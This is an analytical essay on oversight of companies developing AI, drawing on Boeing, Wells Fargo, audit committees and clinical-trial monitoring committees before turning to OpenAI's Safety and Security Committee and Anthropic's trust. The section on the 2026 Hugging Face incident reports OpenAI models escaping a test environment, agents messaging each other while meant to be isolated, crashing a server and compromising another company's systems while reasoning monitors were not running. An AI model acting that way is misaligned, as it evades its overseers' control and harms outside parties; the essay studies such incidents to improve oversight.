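*House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (JURIST, 2020) lists "conflicted representation" as one of the House committee report's five themes. The FAA lets some Boeing employees do certification work on its behalf while Boeing pays them. Management can hire and dismiss these employees, so they are not the regulator's own staff in the sense that matters for a consent body. The people in the training group did work for the FAA and were independent in that sense, but they still relied on Boeing's technical pilots to tell them what was relevant.

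### The criminal case

In a 2021 agreement, the Justice Department deferred prosecution of Boeing on one charge of conspiracy to defraud the United States. Boeing agreed to pay about $2.5 billion, including a $243.6 million criminal penalty. Its admissions did not bind the technical pilots, and in March 2022 a Texas jury acquitted the former chief technical pilot of fraud charges based on the same events.

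In May 2024, the Department of Justice decided that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to set up and enforce a programme to prevent and detect fraud (*United States v. Boeing Company*). According to the Delaware judge Morgan Zurn (2026) in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but the federal court rejected the deal, partly because it was unclear what Boeing had done to breach the earlier one. In May 2025, the department and Boeing signed a two-year non-prosecution agreement, which required another $444.5 million for the victims' families. OPB (2025) reported that the Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal had called any deal that let the company and its executives avoid accountability "a serious mistake".

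In November 2025 the federal judge dismissed the case at the department's request, but made clear that he disagreed (Wicho, 2025, *Boeing se libra, probablemente para siempre, del juicio*). Boeing has therefore admitted the deception but has not been convicted of it.

### The board's duty to ask

US company law gives directors a weak duty to find out about serious problems. The duty comes from *In re Caremark*, a 1996 decision of the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears many of the country's disputes about corporate boards. Caremark, a health-care company, had faced criminal charges over payments to doctors for referrals. The court reasoned that directors must make a good-faith effort to ensure that the company has a system for reporting such problems to them. They can breach this duty by setting up no system, or by setting one up and consciously ignoring its reports.

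Shareholders rarely win these cases because they have to show bad faith, not just carelessness. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), however, the Delaware Supreme Court let a claim proceed against directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Blue Bell's managers had received reports of contamination, but the complaint alleged that the board had no food safety committee and no routine for discussing food safety. The court did not accept the food safety regulation and inspections Blue Bell was subject to as a substitute for the directors' own effort to monitor the company's most central risk.

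Zurn applied the same reasoning to Boeing in September 2021. According to the complaint, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and the directors did not discuss it regularly. Management did not have to send them regular safety reports, and the reports it did send were occasional and mostly about business. Employees could complain about safety inside the company, but there was no channel for passing their complaints to the board. Zurn let the claim against the directors go ahead, including the allegation that they had ignored the warning from the Lion Air crash. Zurn dismissed the claim against Boeing's officers.

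Zurn ruled on whether these allegations, if true, would amount to a breach. At that stage a judge accepts the facts that the shareholders plead and draws reasonable inferences in their favour. The directors objected in their *Director Defendants’ Motion for Clarification* that Zurn had only a "partial record" and said they were confident about what the full record would show. But the shareholders had obtained internal company documents before suing, so the complaint was more than guesswork. Those documents would probably have included some regular safety reports if the board had been receiving them.

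The two sides settled without a trial in November 2021 for $237.5 million, payable to Boeing itself because the shareholders had sued on the company's behalf.

### A board with plenty of reports

The settlement also changed what safety information the board received. Boeing committed to an Aerospace Safety Committee of independent directors and at least three directors with relevant expertise. It also created a safety organisation that reports to both the chief engineer and the committee. The committee was to be told of significant safety incidents within 24 hours, or as soon as practicable. Zurn's 2026 ruling records at least 23 meetings of the committee between January 2022 and July 2024, and the full board discussed aircraft safety every time it met.

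In January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew off a 737 MAX at 15,000 feet over Oregon. Nobody died. Boeing workers had removed four bolts to repair rivets and had not put them back. They made no record of the removal and closed the panel without a quality inspection.

Managers had told the directors about several of the underlying problems, including inexperienced workers, defective parts from the supplier that built the fuselage, repairs late in production and poor record-keeping. Each report also described management's response, which probably made the problem look less urgent. Zurn found that much of the reporting was unrelated to the causes of the blowout, and dismissed a new suit against the directors in August 2026. The law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026) summarised the standard as requiring a good-faith effort, but neither "omniscience nor infallibility".

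Directors can therefore satisfy the law with reports that management writes. The duty requires a board to ask about safety, but offers little protection if management gives a reassuring answer. After the blowout, by contrast, FAA auditors took less than two months to identify 97 alleged breaches of FAA rules at Boeing and its supplier. The auditors knew where to look, and reading files would not have revealed the missing bolts because there was no record of them. But an inspector who compared finished repairs with the paperwork might have noticed how often records were missing.

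### Two bodies after the first crash

Better reporting to the board would probably not have exposed MCAS before the Lion Air crash. Even Boeing's chief technical pilot had learned of the wider speed range by accident, and a quarterly safety report would have been very unlikely to include his chat messages. The training group came much closer to finding out. It had the expertise to see why the change mattered and had even asked about the right simulator flight.

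The board's failure to ask questions became more serious after the first crash. In the 132 days before the second, a safety committee could have questioned the engineers and pressed management on whether the aircraft should keep flying. The crash of a nearly new aircraft was reason enough to ask, even if the committee did not suspect a cover-up.

The FAA learned about the wider range in those months but grounded the MAX only after the Ethiopian Airlines crash. By then the training group knew the technical fact but not the history behind it. According to the Justice Department, the second technical pilot told an FAA employee that he had not known about the change. He also caused Boeing to give a presentation stating that it and the group had "discussed and agreed on" removing MCAS from the report. The two sides had agreed, but the presentation left out the November 2016 chat. If the FAA had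 seen that chat, it would have had good reason to doubt whatever else Boeing was telling it about the aircraft.

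## Audit committees and clinical-trial monitoring committees

At Boeing, the pilots who described MCAS to the regulator were also trying to get a particular decision from it. Two other kinds of oversight body exist partly to avoid this conflict of interest. The audit committee of a US listed company hires the outside accountants who check management's figures. The data monitoring committee of a clinical trial receives results that the drug's maker normally cannot see.

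### What section 301 gives an audit committee

In section 301 of the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, the US Congress moved the power to appoint the outside auditor from executives to the audit committee. The committee also sets the auditor's fee and oversees its work, and the auditor reports directly to the committee. Under Securities and Exchange Commission rules, summarised in FindLaw's *SEC Adopts Final Rules Requiring Listing Standards for Audit Committee Independence*, the committee can hire its own lawyers and other advisers, and it must set up a procedure for employees to complain about accounting confidentially and anonymously. The company pays for all this, but the committee decides how much money it needs.

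An audit committee has some form of audit access, some help that management does not control and a direct channel from employees, but all three concern the accounts. An AI company that lists its shares must have such a committee, but section 301 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act does not entitle the committee to see the log of a hacking test.

It is hard to show that section 301 itself made accounts more reliable, because the same Act also made executives responsible for financial reports and prohibited improper influence on audits. EY (2017), one of the largest audit firms, lists independent audit committees among the Act's main components, along with a new regulator that inspects auditors and can punish them. Any improvement might have come from the inspections. The number of times companies correct their published accounts is not a clear measure of reliability either, because stricter auditors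 find more old mistakes. The greater transparency that Armstrong and colleagues found is at most indirect evidence for section 301, because they studied the stock exchanges' board rules.

### How Wells Fargo's directors were misinformed

Wells Fargo, one of the largest US banks, was subject to these rules when its branch employees opened accounts customers had not requested. Its retail division set sales goals so high that it expected only half of its regions to meet them, and many employees feared losing their jobs if they fell short. The most detailed account is the *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), which the bank's independent directors produced with the law firm Shearman & Sterling.

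The audit committee's papers had mentioned "gaming" of the sales goals since at least 2002. But one of the two reports containing these mentions was 50 to 150 pages long each quarter, and both grouped sales misconduct with matters such as embezzlement. Before 2014, the subject appeared in the papers' executive overview only twice. Nobody thought the sums were large enough to affect the bank's published accounts, which are an audit committee's main concern.

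After the Los Angeles Times exposed the practices in December 2013, much of the oversight moved to the board's Risk Committee. The Los Angeles city attorney sued the bank in May 2015, and the Risk Committee asked how many people the division had dismissed over sales practices. A draft of management's presentation put the figure at about 1% of branch banking employees for 2013 and 2014. A lawyer questioned the basis for the figure, and it was removed from the draft during a conference call. None of the participants interviewed could remember why. Judging by emails, it was most likely removed because the division's risk officer, backed by the division's head, Carrie Tolstedt, argued that it was unreliable. The head of internal investigations, whose department had counted 1,229 dismissals and resignations in 2013 and 1,293 in 2014, had defended the figure.

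Management told the committee about 230 dismissals instead. This figure was accurate, but it covered only one investigation, which had started in Southern California and pursued only the more flagrant cases. The total for the two years was eleven times as high. Even 230 shocked the directors, who harshly criticised the presentation, but they left the meeting believing that the total was between 200 and 300.

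| When directors received the figure | Employees who lost their jobs over sales practices | What the figure covered |
|---|---|---|
| May 2015 | 230 | One investigation, 2013–14 |
| May 2016 | 1,327 and 960 | The whole division in 2014 and in 2015 |
| July 2016 | 483 | The whole division, January to May 2016 |
| September 2016 | About 5,300 | January 2011 to March 2016 |

The low figure probably affected at least one decision. When directors set executives' pay in February 2016, they still thought the problem was mostly in Southern California. Several challenged the chief executive's proposal to treat Tolstedt like the rest of the senior team, but they gave in when he persisted.

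The chief ethics officer provided the first accurate figures in May 2016, after members of the audit committee had asked for the ethics office to be more involved. The board did not learn the five-year total until that September, when the bank settled with the city attorney and two federal regulators. By then, the audit committee had received figures that added up to 2,770, so at least some directors knew that 230 was far too low.

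The directors had an obvious interest in stressing what management hid from them. Bloxham (2017), in *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, objected that they had largely ignored their own central role. The House Committee on Financial Services' *Republican Staff Report* also points to red flags going back to 2004. The directors did admit that they should have demanded more detailed plans and pushed harder for a change of leadership. Tolstedt declined an interview on her lawyers' advice, so her explanation is missing.

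By February 2016 the bank had more than 10,000 people monitoring risk, so a shortage of staff does not explain the failure, but these people worked for management. For his view of the division, the chief risk officer relied on the same risk officer who had disputed the 1% figure. In December 2013 the bank's internal auditors had rated the division's system for detecting sales abuses "Effective" because it was finding offenders and the bank was firing them. The auditors did not interview bankers to find out why there were so many offenders.

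The directors could have asked the head of internal investigations, who had the number ready. With access to the bank's databases, they might also have seen the problem years earlier. For the 2017 investigation, consultants with unrestricted access measured the share of new accounts that received more than a trivial deposit. It fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012, which suggests that a growing number of customers had not wanted the accounts. The division tracked this measure itself, but when Tolstedt addressed the Risk Committee in April 2015, she emphasised a report card on which 93% of branches were "Acceptable".

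An AI safety body could have the same problem if it could see only the tests named in a safety framework. It would know a great deal about those tests but might hear about everything else from the managers responsible for it.

### How a trial keeps results from its sponsor

In a clinical trial, researchers randomly assign patients to a new treatment or to a comparison, often a placebo. In a double-blind trial, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting which, so their hopes for the drug cannot affect the care or how they judge the outcome. But a data monitoring committee, a small group of outside doctors and at least one statistician, has to notice before the trial ends if the drug is killing people.

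The US Food and Drug Administration's *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006) describes how these committees work. The committee and the sponsor (the company or agency responsible for the trial) agree on a charter and a plan for the interim analyses before anyone analyses results by treatment group. A statistician, preferably one with no part in running the trial, then compares the groups and reports the results directly to the committee. The sponsor's representatives can attend an open session about matters such as recruitment, where they see only figures for all groups combined. They leave before the closed session, in which the committee and the statistician discuss the comparison. The committee then gives the sponsor a recommendation, which may be a single sentence advising it to continue the trial.

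The FDA keeps the comparison from the sponsor partly because someone who knows the results may reveal them by accident, even through a facial expression. More importantly, sponsors sometimes need to change a trial while it is running. Suppose a drug seems to prevent heart attacks but not strokes, and the sponsor proposes to count only heart attacks. The change may be reasonable if the sponsor hasn't seen the results, but if it has, nobody can tell how far they influenced the proposal. In the earlier example of the 40 hacking tasks, executives asked to raise the threshold when they knew that a model was about to reach it. A sponsor without access to interim results could not time a request that way.

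The more often the committee analyzes the data, the more likely it is to get a false alarm. If a drug has no effect and the committee applies the usual 5% standard at five evenly spaced analyses, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%. The plan therefore sets stricter limits for the early analyses. These limits guide the committee but do not bind it. The committee usually needs less evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit, so the FDA recommends that it know which group is receiving the new drug, rather than seeing results only for "Group A" and "Group B".

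Monitoring committees are not fully independent of the sponsor, which generally chooses the members, pays them and defines their task. The FDA advises against appointing people with a financial stake in the result or strong views about the treatment, but it also warns that too strict a definition of independence would exclude the people who know most. An AI safety body that barred everyone with strong views on AI risk would have few experts to choose from.

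In a draft revision of its guidance, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), the FDA says trials usually use an independent statistician who is separated from decisions about the trial. In its 2006 guidance, the FDA acknowledged that trials often used their main statistician for this work, mostly without trouble. The revision had not taken effect by July 2026. Both documents are advisory, and the FDA requires a monitoring committee only for some emergency research in which patients cannot give consent.

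### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

A heart attack can leave a patient with extra heartbeats, which sometimes develop into a fatal rhythm disturbance. Several drugs suppressed the extra beats, so it was reasonable to expect them to save lives. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute had tested four drugs in a pilot study of 500 patients, but the study was too small to show any effect on deaths, according to the trial record on Veeva.

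The institute's main trial tested three drugs and admitted patients only if a drug had already suppressed their extra heartbeats. In 1989, on the monitoring committee's advice, researchers stopped giving patients two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. In the final count, reported by NEJM Journal Watch (1991), 63 of the 755 patients on these two drugs had died after an average of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

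| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbed heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

If the drugs had made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 trials. These figures come from the final analysis, and the committee had seen somewhat fewer deaths when it acted.

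Without the comparison, the harm would have been very hard to see. Patients who have had heart attacks sometimes die of heart problems, so no single death showed that the drugs were harmful. Combined figures would have shown that 5.9% of patients had died, which is compatible with harmful, harmless or even helpful drugs. Non-fatal problems such as fainting and further heart attacks were equally common in both groups, so a doctor watching for warning signs would have been reassured.

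The trial continued with the third drug, moricizine. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) describes how the researchers changed the enrolment rules to recruit patients at greater risk of serious rhythm disturbances. The committee's evidence therefore allowed a narrower response than ending the whole study.

### Advice from the better-informed side

Data monitoring committees usually have no veto; they make recommendations, and the sponsor decides whether to follow them. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the sponsor has formal authority, but the committee may have much of the real authority because it alone has seen how outcomes compare between the treatment and control groups. A sponsor that rejected a recommendation to stop a trial would be overruling people who knew more than it did about whether the drug was harming patients.

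The sponsor would also find it hard to ignore the committee's advice quietly. The advice is not binding, but when a committee recommends a change because of serious and unexpected harm, the law requires the sponsor to investigate. If the sponsor concludes that the drug is associated with the harm, it must report this to the FDA and to the doctors running the trial.

The heart trial is only a partial test of how well advice works, because its sponsor was a public institute with no drug to sell. A company with billions of dollars at stake might be slower to stop a trial. Still, the case suggests that a right to be consulted, combined with independent evidence, can be more useful than a veto without such evidence.

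AI companies probably cannot copy the blinding, because developers use test scores to decide how to train a model. Drug companies have a similar problem in early trials. The industry group PhRMA objected that sponsors need data throughout such trials, so an independent statistician may not be necessary, according to RAPS, an association for regulatory professionals.

But a committee can receive data directly even if the sponsor sees it too. A separate testing team could send every score to the consent body and management at the same time. In the hacking example, the body would then have known about the score of 18 before it read the executives' memo.

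### What AI safety lacks

Both kinds of committee rely on measures agreed on in advance. Accountants have common rules for recording a loss, and a death in a trial is counted the same way whoever reports it. AI companies, however, mostly write their own tests and thresholds, and experts can reasonably disagree about what it implies when a model solves 18 of 40 hacking tasks.

The heart drugs show why the choice of measure matters. Extra heartbeats were easy to count and the drugs reliably reduced them, so an independent committee that looked only at this count would have judged the drugs a success. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* discusses the philosopher Holman's argument that the drug industry's financial interests had distorted the evidence on these medicines. Sending results straight to a committee does not correct that kind of distortion if the sponsor chose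 what to measure.

The committees can also draw on established professions. Auditors answer to a regulator that inspects their work, and trial statisticians share well-tested methods for interim analysis. AI has capable outside testers, but no comparable regulator inspects their work, and they have no common standard for when a test is good enough. A consent body that hired outside testers would largely have to judge the quality of their work itself.

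The law gives companies strong reasons to accept this scrutiny. Executives who improperly influence an audit break the law, and a drug company that compromises its trial may fail to get its product approved. By contrast, an AI company can release a model in the United States without a regulator accepting its safety tests. California's Senate Bill 53 makes a company's framework binding, but the company writes it.

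Of these gaps, the lack of agreed measures will probably take longest to close, because researchers cannot validate a test for catastrophic risk by waiting to see how many people die, as the heart trial did. By contrast, Congress could create liability in a single Act, as it did for auditors in 2002, and demand for qualified testers would follow.

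## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee since 2024

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can veto the release of a model, a power that most clinical-trial monitoring committees lack. But it gets most of its information about the model from OpenAI's managers.

### From advice to approval

OpenAI's board created the committee in May 2024, six months after dismissing and rehiring Sam Altman. Altman was a member, along with three other directors and several of the company's technical leaders, and the committee could only make recommendations to the full board. In September 2024 OpenAI turned it into an independent oversight committee. Altman left the committee, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became the chair. The committee gained the power to delay releases, but OpenAI announced that it would be "briefed by company leadership" on the safety tests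 of major models, so its members, though now independent of management, still relied on it for information.

The board defined the committee's powers in a document dated 15 September 2024, which OpenAI has not published. A group that had opposed OpenAI's restructuring plans, made up of lawyers, campaigners and a former employee, asked for its release in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025).

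The restructuring, completed in October 2025, turned OpenAI's business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit kept the SSC and the power to appoint the company's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states, agreed not to oppose the plan in return for a list of commitments.

### What the agreements give the committee

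In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI promised the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's actions relating to safety and security, which would seem to include changes to a safety framework. But the right must be "consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization", meaning before the restructuring. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the committee had only "visibility" into changes to the framework. If that was the practice, the SSC cannot stop a change to the rules for judging a model, even though it can stop the model itself.

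The contract between the nonprofit and the company might settle the question. OpenAI had to send it to the attorney general but has not made it public. The memorandum also lists six steps that the company cannot take without the nonprofit's written approval. These include amending its corporate governance guidelines but not amending the safety framework.

The power to halt a release is much clearer, since it applies even to a model that meets the company's own thresholds. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the same power. Both agreements also require the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide on safety and security. This gives directors a legal reason to resist commercial pressure, but it does not help a director who hasn't heard about a problem.

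Kolter cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend all board and committee meetings. He receives whatever the company regularly shares with its directors, along with anything else they get about safety. This stops management from telling the directors something and leaving him out. If management tells the directors nothing, however, this clause gives Kolter no right to investigate for himself.

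The clause on resources may be stronger. The company must give the nonprofit, free of charge, the staff and resources it reasonably needs for its mission, including access to research, models and employees. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. The SSC might use this clause to get expert help and something close to audit access. But people on loan from the company would not be the committee's own staff, and their careers would still depend on the company's management. And in September 2026, nine of the nonprofit's ten directors also sat on the company's board, so a dispute between the two boards would mostly have been among the same people.

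The memorandum also lets California's attorney general hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, but they can review only transactions that require 21 days' notice, such as a change of control or a headquarters move out of state, and not a model or a new safety framework. Senior company managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of the nonprofit's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available twice a year. The memorandum has no similar provision for the SSC, so the state too may hear about safety mainly from the company. Jennings told Delaware Public Media (2025) that she was "not shy" and would sue if necessary, but she would first have to learn of a problem.

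### Two formal delays

Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026 that the SSC had twice formally requested a delay of a model, according to the trial transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain (2026). "Many other times", he said, the committee had asked for information or more data before its final review, which had also delayed the model. He said the committee had met no pushback.

His testimony is the best evidence so far that a part-time body can act on information management supplies. He also confirmed that the nonprofit had hired its first full-time employees only a few months before the trial, so the committee had apparently managed without its own staff.

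The delays caused by questions may matter more than the two formal ones. If a model cannot launch until the committee finishes its review, each day management spends preparing an answer postpones the launch, so management has good reason to answer quickly and fully. Facebook had no such reason when it declined to answer seven of the Oversight Board's questions in the Trump case. To delay a launch, the SSC only has to say that it hasn't seen enough, not prove that the model is dangerous.

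Not For Private Gain found the testimony encouraging but noted that it lacked detail about when and why the committee had used its powers. The rate of formal delays also depends on how many models the committee reviewed. If it had reviewed 30, two delays would be about 7% of its decisions, well above the 2.5% of decisions in which the Israeli boards studied by Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach disagreed with the chief executive. If it had reviewed 200, the rate would be 1%. Kolter's account also establishes only that the committee noticed some gaps in the information it received. Wells Fargo's directors asked questions too, but still came away believing a figure that was far too low.

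All the delays Kolter described concerned models on their way to release, not models in training or internal testing.

### What OpenAI's staff noticed before the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's most serious known safety failure of 2026 happened during internal training and testing. On 21 July the company disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face. The dates below come from a review by Not For Private Gain, which draws on reports from both companies and on press coverage.

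| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff knew or did |
|---|---|
| May | A team notices AI agents that should be isolated from one another exchanging messages, but does not grasp the significance |
| 27 June | Responders link suspicious activity to a test and advise that stopping it "was not required" |
| 4 July | Agents crash an internal server, and the company repairs it |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its tests of hacking ability |
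| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly discloses an attack on its systems |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its own models were responsible and that the SSC will oversee the investigation |

For about a week after the attack, OpenAI did not know that its models had carried it out. It found out only after Hugging Face made the attack public and reported it to the police.

The SSC first appears in this account on 21 July. Not For Private Gain leaves open whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier failures or whether it took part in the decisions that followed. The committee may have known about the failures since May, or it may have learned about them around the same time as the public.

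The information failed to reach the committee for different reasons at different stages. In May, employees probably would not have reported the messages even through a direct channel to the committee, because those who saw them did not think they mattered. Independent staff with access to OpenAI's systems could have found the messages, since the agents eventually exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, but only by looking before early July, when OpenAI rebuilt the server and accidentally erased the message board.

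By 27 June the responders knew that something was wrong with the test but judged that it could continue. A safety specialist working for the SSC might have disagreed if someone had passed on the facts. Boeing's safety committee was supposed to hear about significant incidents within 24 hours. Under such a rule the SSC would have heard by 28 June, nine days before OpenAI resumed testing, if the responders had called the incident significant. They might not have, because they saw no need to stop the test. A better rule would require a report whenever a model gets outside the limits set for it, even if the incident looks harmless.

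The decision to resume testing on 7 July would have been a natural point to require the committee's consent. The approval right may have covered that decision, because it extends to practices in developing models as well as releasing them, but outsiders cannot tell without seeing the contract.

In the week after the attack, nobody at OpenAI knew the answer, so neither a briefing nor a hotline could have informed the committee. OpenAI has acknowledged that the monitors it uses to check models' written reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". The committee might have found that gap earlier by asking for a list of all tests and training runs the monitors did not cover.

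Not For Private Gain concludes that the incident was foreseeable and avoidable. That is easier to say in hindsight. The group also acknowledges that models from Anthropic and Meta got into other organisations' systems. A company that tests models for hacking ability must see a lot of strange behaviour that comes to nothing. According to one OpenAI employee, "related incidents have been happening for a while". Staff may therefore have stopped finding them alarming, but a committee that heard about several at once might have reacted differently.

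### The outside investigators

METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that studies risks from advanced AI, carried out what they called a brief independent investigation. METR published it on 26 August, the same day OpenAI released its own technical report. The two groups examined the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, which almost certainly required records from inside OpenAI.

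The investigators' technical contact at OpenAI was Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the SSC and two other bodies, Korbak and his colleagues Wang and Balesni describe the investigation as without precedent and recall that "internal policies were being developed in real time". OpenAI seems to have worked out at least some of its rules for dealing with the investigators during the investigation.

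The investigators published their findings themselves, so the committee did not have to rely on management's summary. But neither Not For Private Gain nor Korbak and colleagues describe the investigators as working for the committee, although OpenAI had given it oversight of the company's investigation. If the committee had hired them, it could have chosen their questions and asked to see the evidence behind their conclusions.

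OpenAI later dismissed Korbak and his two co-authors, who wrote that they had acted within the company's norms at the time. The letter gives only their side. Whatever the reasons for the dismissals, outside investigators are in a weak position if they rely on employees' goodwill, because management can dismiss those employees. A body with a contractual right to the records would not have to ask employees to risk their jobs.

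### Two frameworks

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026, less than two months before the disclosure. The document is meant to satisfy a European Union code of practice for AI developers and California's Senate Bill 53. Not For Private Gain calls it a "watered-down version" of the *Preparedness Framework* and points to these differences.

| Subject | *Preparedness Framework* | *Frontier Governance Framework* |
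|---|---|---|
| A model reaches the Critical level | OpenAI stops developing it further | No equivalent commitment |
| Outside testing | OpenAI works with third parties on tests of models and safeguards | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| Internal Safety Advisory Group | Assesses threats, thresholds and safeguards | No equivalent role |
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered | Mostly not covered |

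OpenAI has kept its broader *Preparedness Framework* in force alongside its narrower legal framework. In August it paused a significant part of its work on Astra and its cybersecurity models until it could meet stricter security requirements. But California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each breach of the developer's own legal framework. A company worried about fines would therefore find it easiest to abandon the promises that appear only in the *Preparedness Framework*. The fine is tiny for a company that investors valued at $852 billion in March 2026, so bad publicity may be the stronger deterrent.

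The SSC is not known to have reviewed the *Frontier Governance Framework* before its publication. OpenAI must present material updates to the committee, but a first version is not an update. A reader could find what the new framework left out by comparing it with the old one, but not by checking the old one for amendments, because OpenAI hadn't changed the old text.

OpenAI had committed to reviewing the older framework at least once a year, but the April 2025 version was still current 17 months later. That version predates the split between the nonprofit and the company and doesn't include the agreed power to halt releases. It also contains no specific safeguards for models at the Critical level. Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI had to improvise when Astra reached that level.

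*OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the company deployed Astra at the start of September. The SSC therefore presumably agreed to the release, and if so, it had to judge the safeguards without a written standard. The improvised measures may still have been demanding. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) estimates that the new monitoring needs about 20% more computing, which is a lot for a company to take on voluntarily. OpenAI does not seem to have published the promised revision of the framework by early December.

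### Who works for the committee

In its 2025 statement, Not For Private Gain argued that part-time directors alone could not oversee a company with thousands of employees. It wanted the SSC to have full-time staff and consultants so that the committee would be more than a "rubber stamp". Ten months later, the group had found no public evidence that anyone at the nonprofit worked on overseeing the company. The nonprofit had hired people to make grants and run its operations, and still had no chief executive.

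OpenAI responds that its safety experts work at the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "does AI research and ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". Kolter testified that about 200 people at OpenAI work on safety, according to techyes (2026), a site that reproduces The Verge's coverage of the trial. They include teams for testing, alignment and the *Preparedness Framework*.

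Taylor has a point, because a small staff at the nonprofit could not repeat the work of 200 people and would need their data anyway. But the SSC needs only a few people who can check OpenAI's records. In March 2026 the nonprofit planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. Ten specialists at $1 million each would use at most 1% of that, so the nonprofit could afford them.

Because the committee relies on the company's teams, it is also vulnerable when management reorganises them. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a dispute over a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team still exists. Even if it does, the California memorandum does not expressly require management to get the SSC's consent before moving or dissolving a team that supplies the committee's evidence.

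Independent staff would not eliminate conflicts of interest. Not For Private Gain counts six of the nonprofit's ten directors in September 2026 as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. One of them, Adam D'Angelo, joined the SSC in 2024 and runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major OpenAI customer. The nonprofit will also receive extra shares if the company's value grows at least tenfold within 15 years. The group pointed out in 2025 that this could tempt the committee to favour speed. Independent staff could at least make it harder for a director with such an interest to ignore bad news.

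### A new member and four outside assessors

Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI until 2021 and helped develop a central method for training language models, joined the nonprofit's board and the SSC in September 2026. Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 15% over three years. With his background, he could judge the quality of a test with less help than other members, but he would still have to find out which tests OpenAI had run.

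Christiano's appointment may also help OpenAI meet a deadline. Both attorneys general required that, within a year of the restructuring, a second director besides Kolter serve only on the nonprofit's board. Christiano did not mention whether he would stay off the company's board. Even if he does, he may not satisfy California's agreement. Delaware requires the nonprofit to have two such directors, but California's text refers to "at least one current NFP director" (NFP means the nonprofit), which, read literally, could mean someone who was already on the board in October 2025.

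The company also had to publish a report at least once a year on progress toward its mission. None had appeared by September 2026, but the first was not due until around the end of October. Not For Private Gain wanted the report to cover when the SSC had heard about safety incidents, how the committee had used its powers, and what staff and money it had. The agreement requires only that the report demonstrate progress, so OpenAI could comply without including any of this information.

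In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work inside the company as assessors. They get more access than most outside testers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI as offering training data, source code, monitoring systems and unfinished versions of models, depending on what each assessment needs. METR can set its own priorities while examining OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success.

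These assessors have a form of audit access, but OpenAI decides how far it extends. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working for four months under "scoped rules of access". In September Altman had promised outside evaluators access like employees have. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of this. Mowshowitz agrees that it breaks the promise but welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily.

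Apollo's agreement restricts what it can publish. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose that. The SSC should not have to rely on the published version, and could ask to see the full findings, including what employees told the assessors, before it approves the next major release.

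## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy

OpenAI's safety committee can halt a model but probably can't stop a change to the rules for judging models. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) can't stop such a change either, but it elects most of the directors who vote on one. It also has a narrow veto over some of the company's risk reports.

### Power over the board

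The trustees own no shares in Anthropic and choose new trustees themselves after consulting the company. Anthropic's original announcement, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, described a body with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined in July 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Kahn's *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (2026) reported Stubbs's appointment in October. Neither man is known mainly for work on AI safety, and Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) called the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

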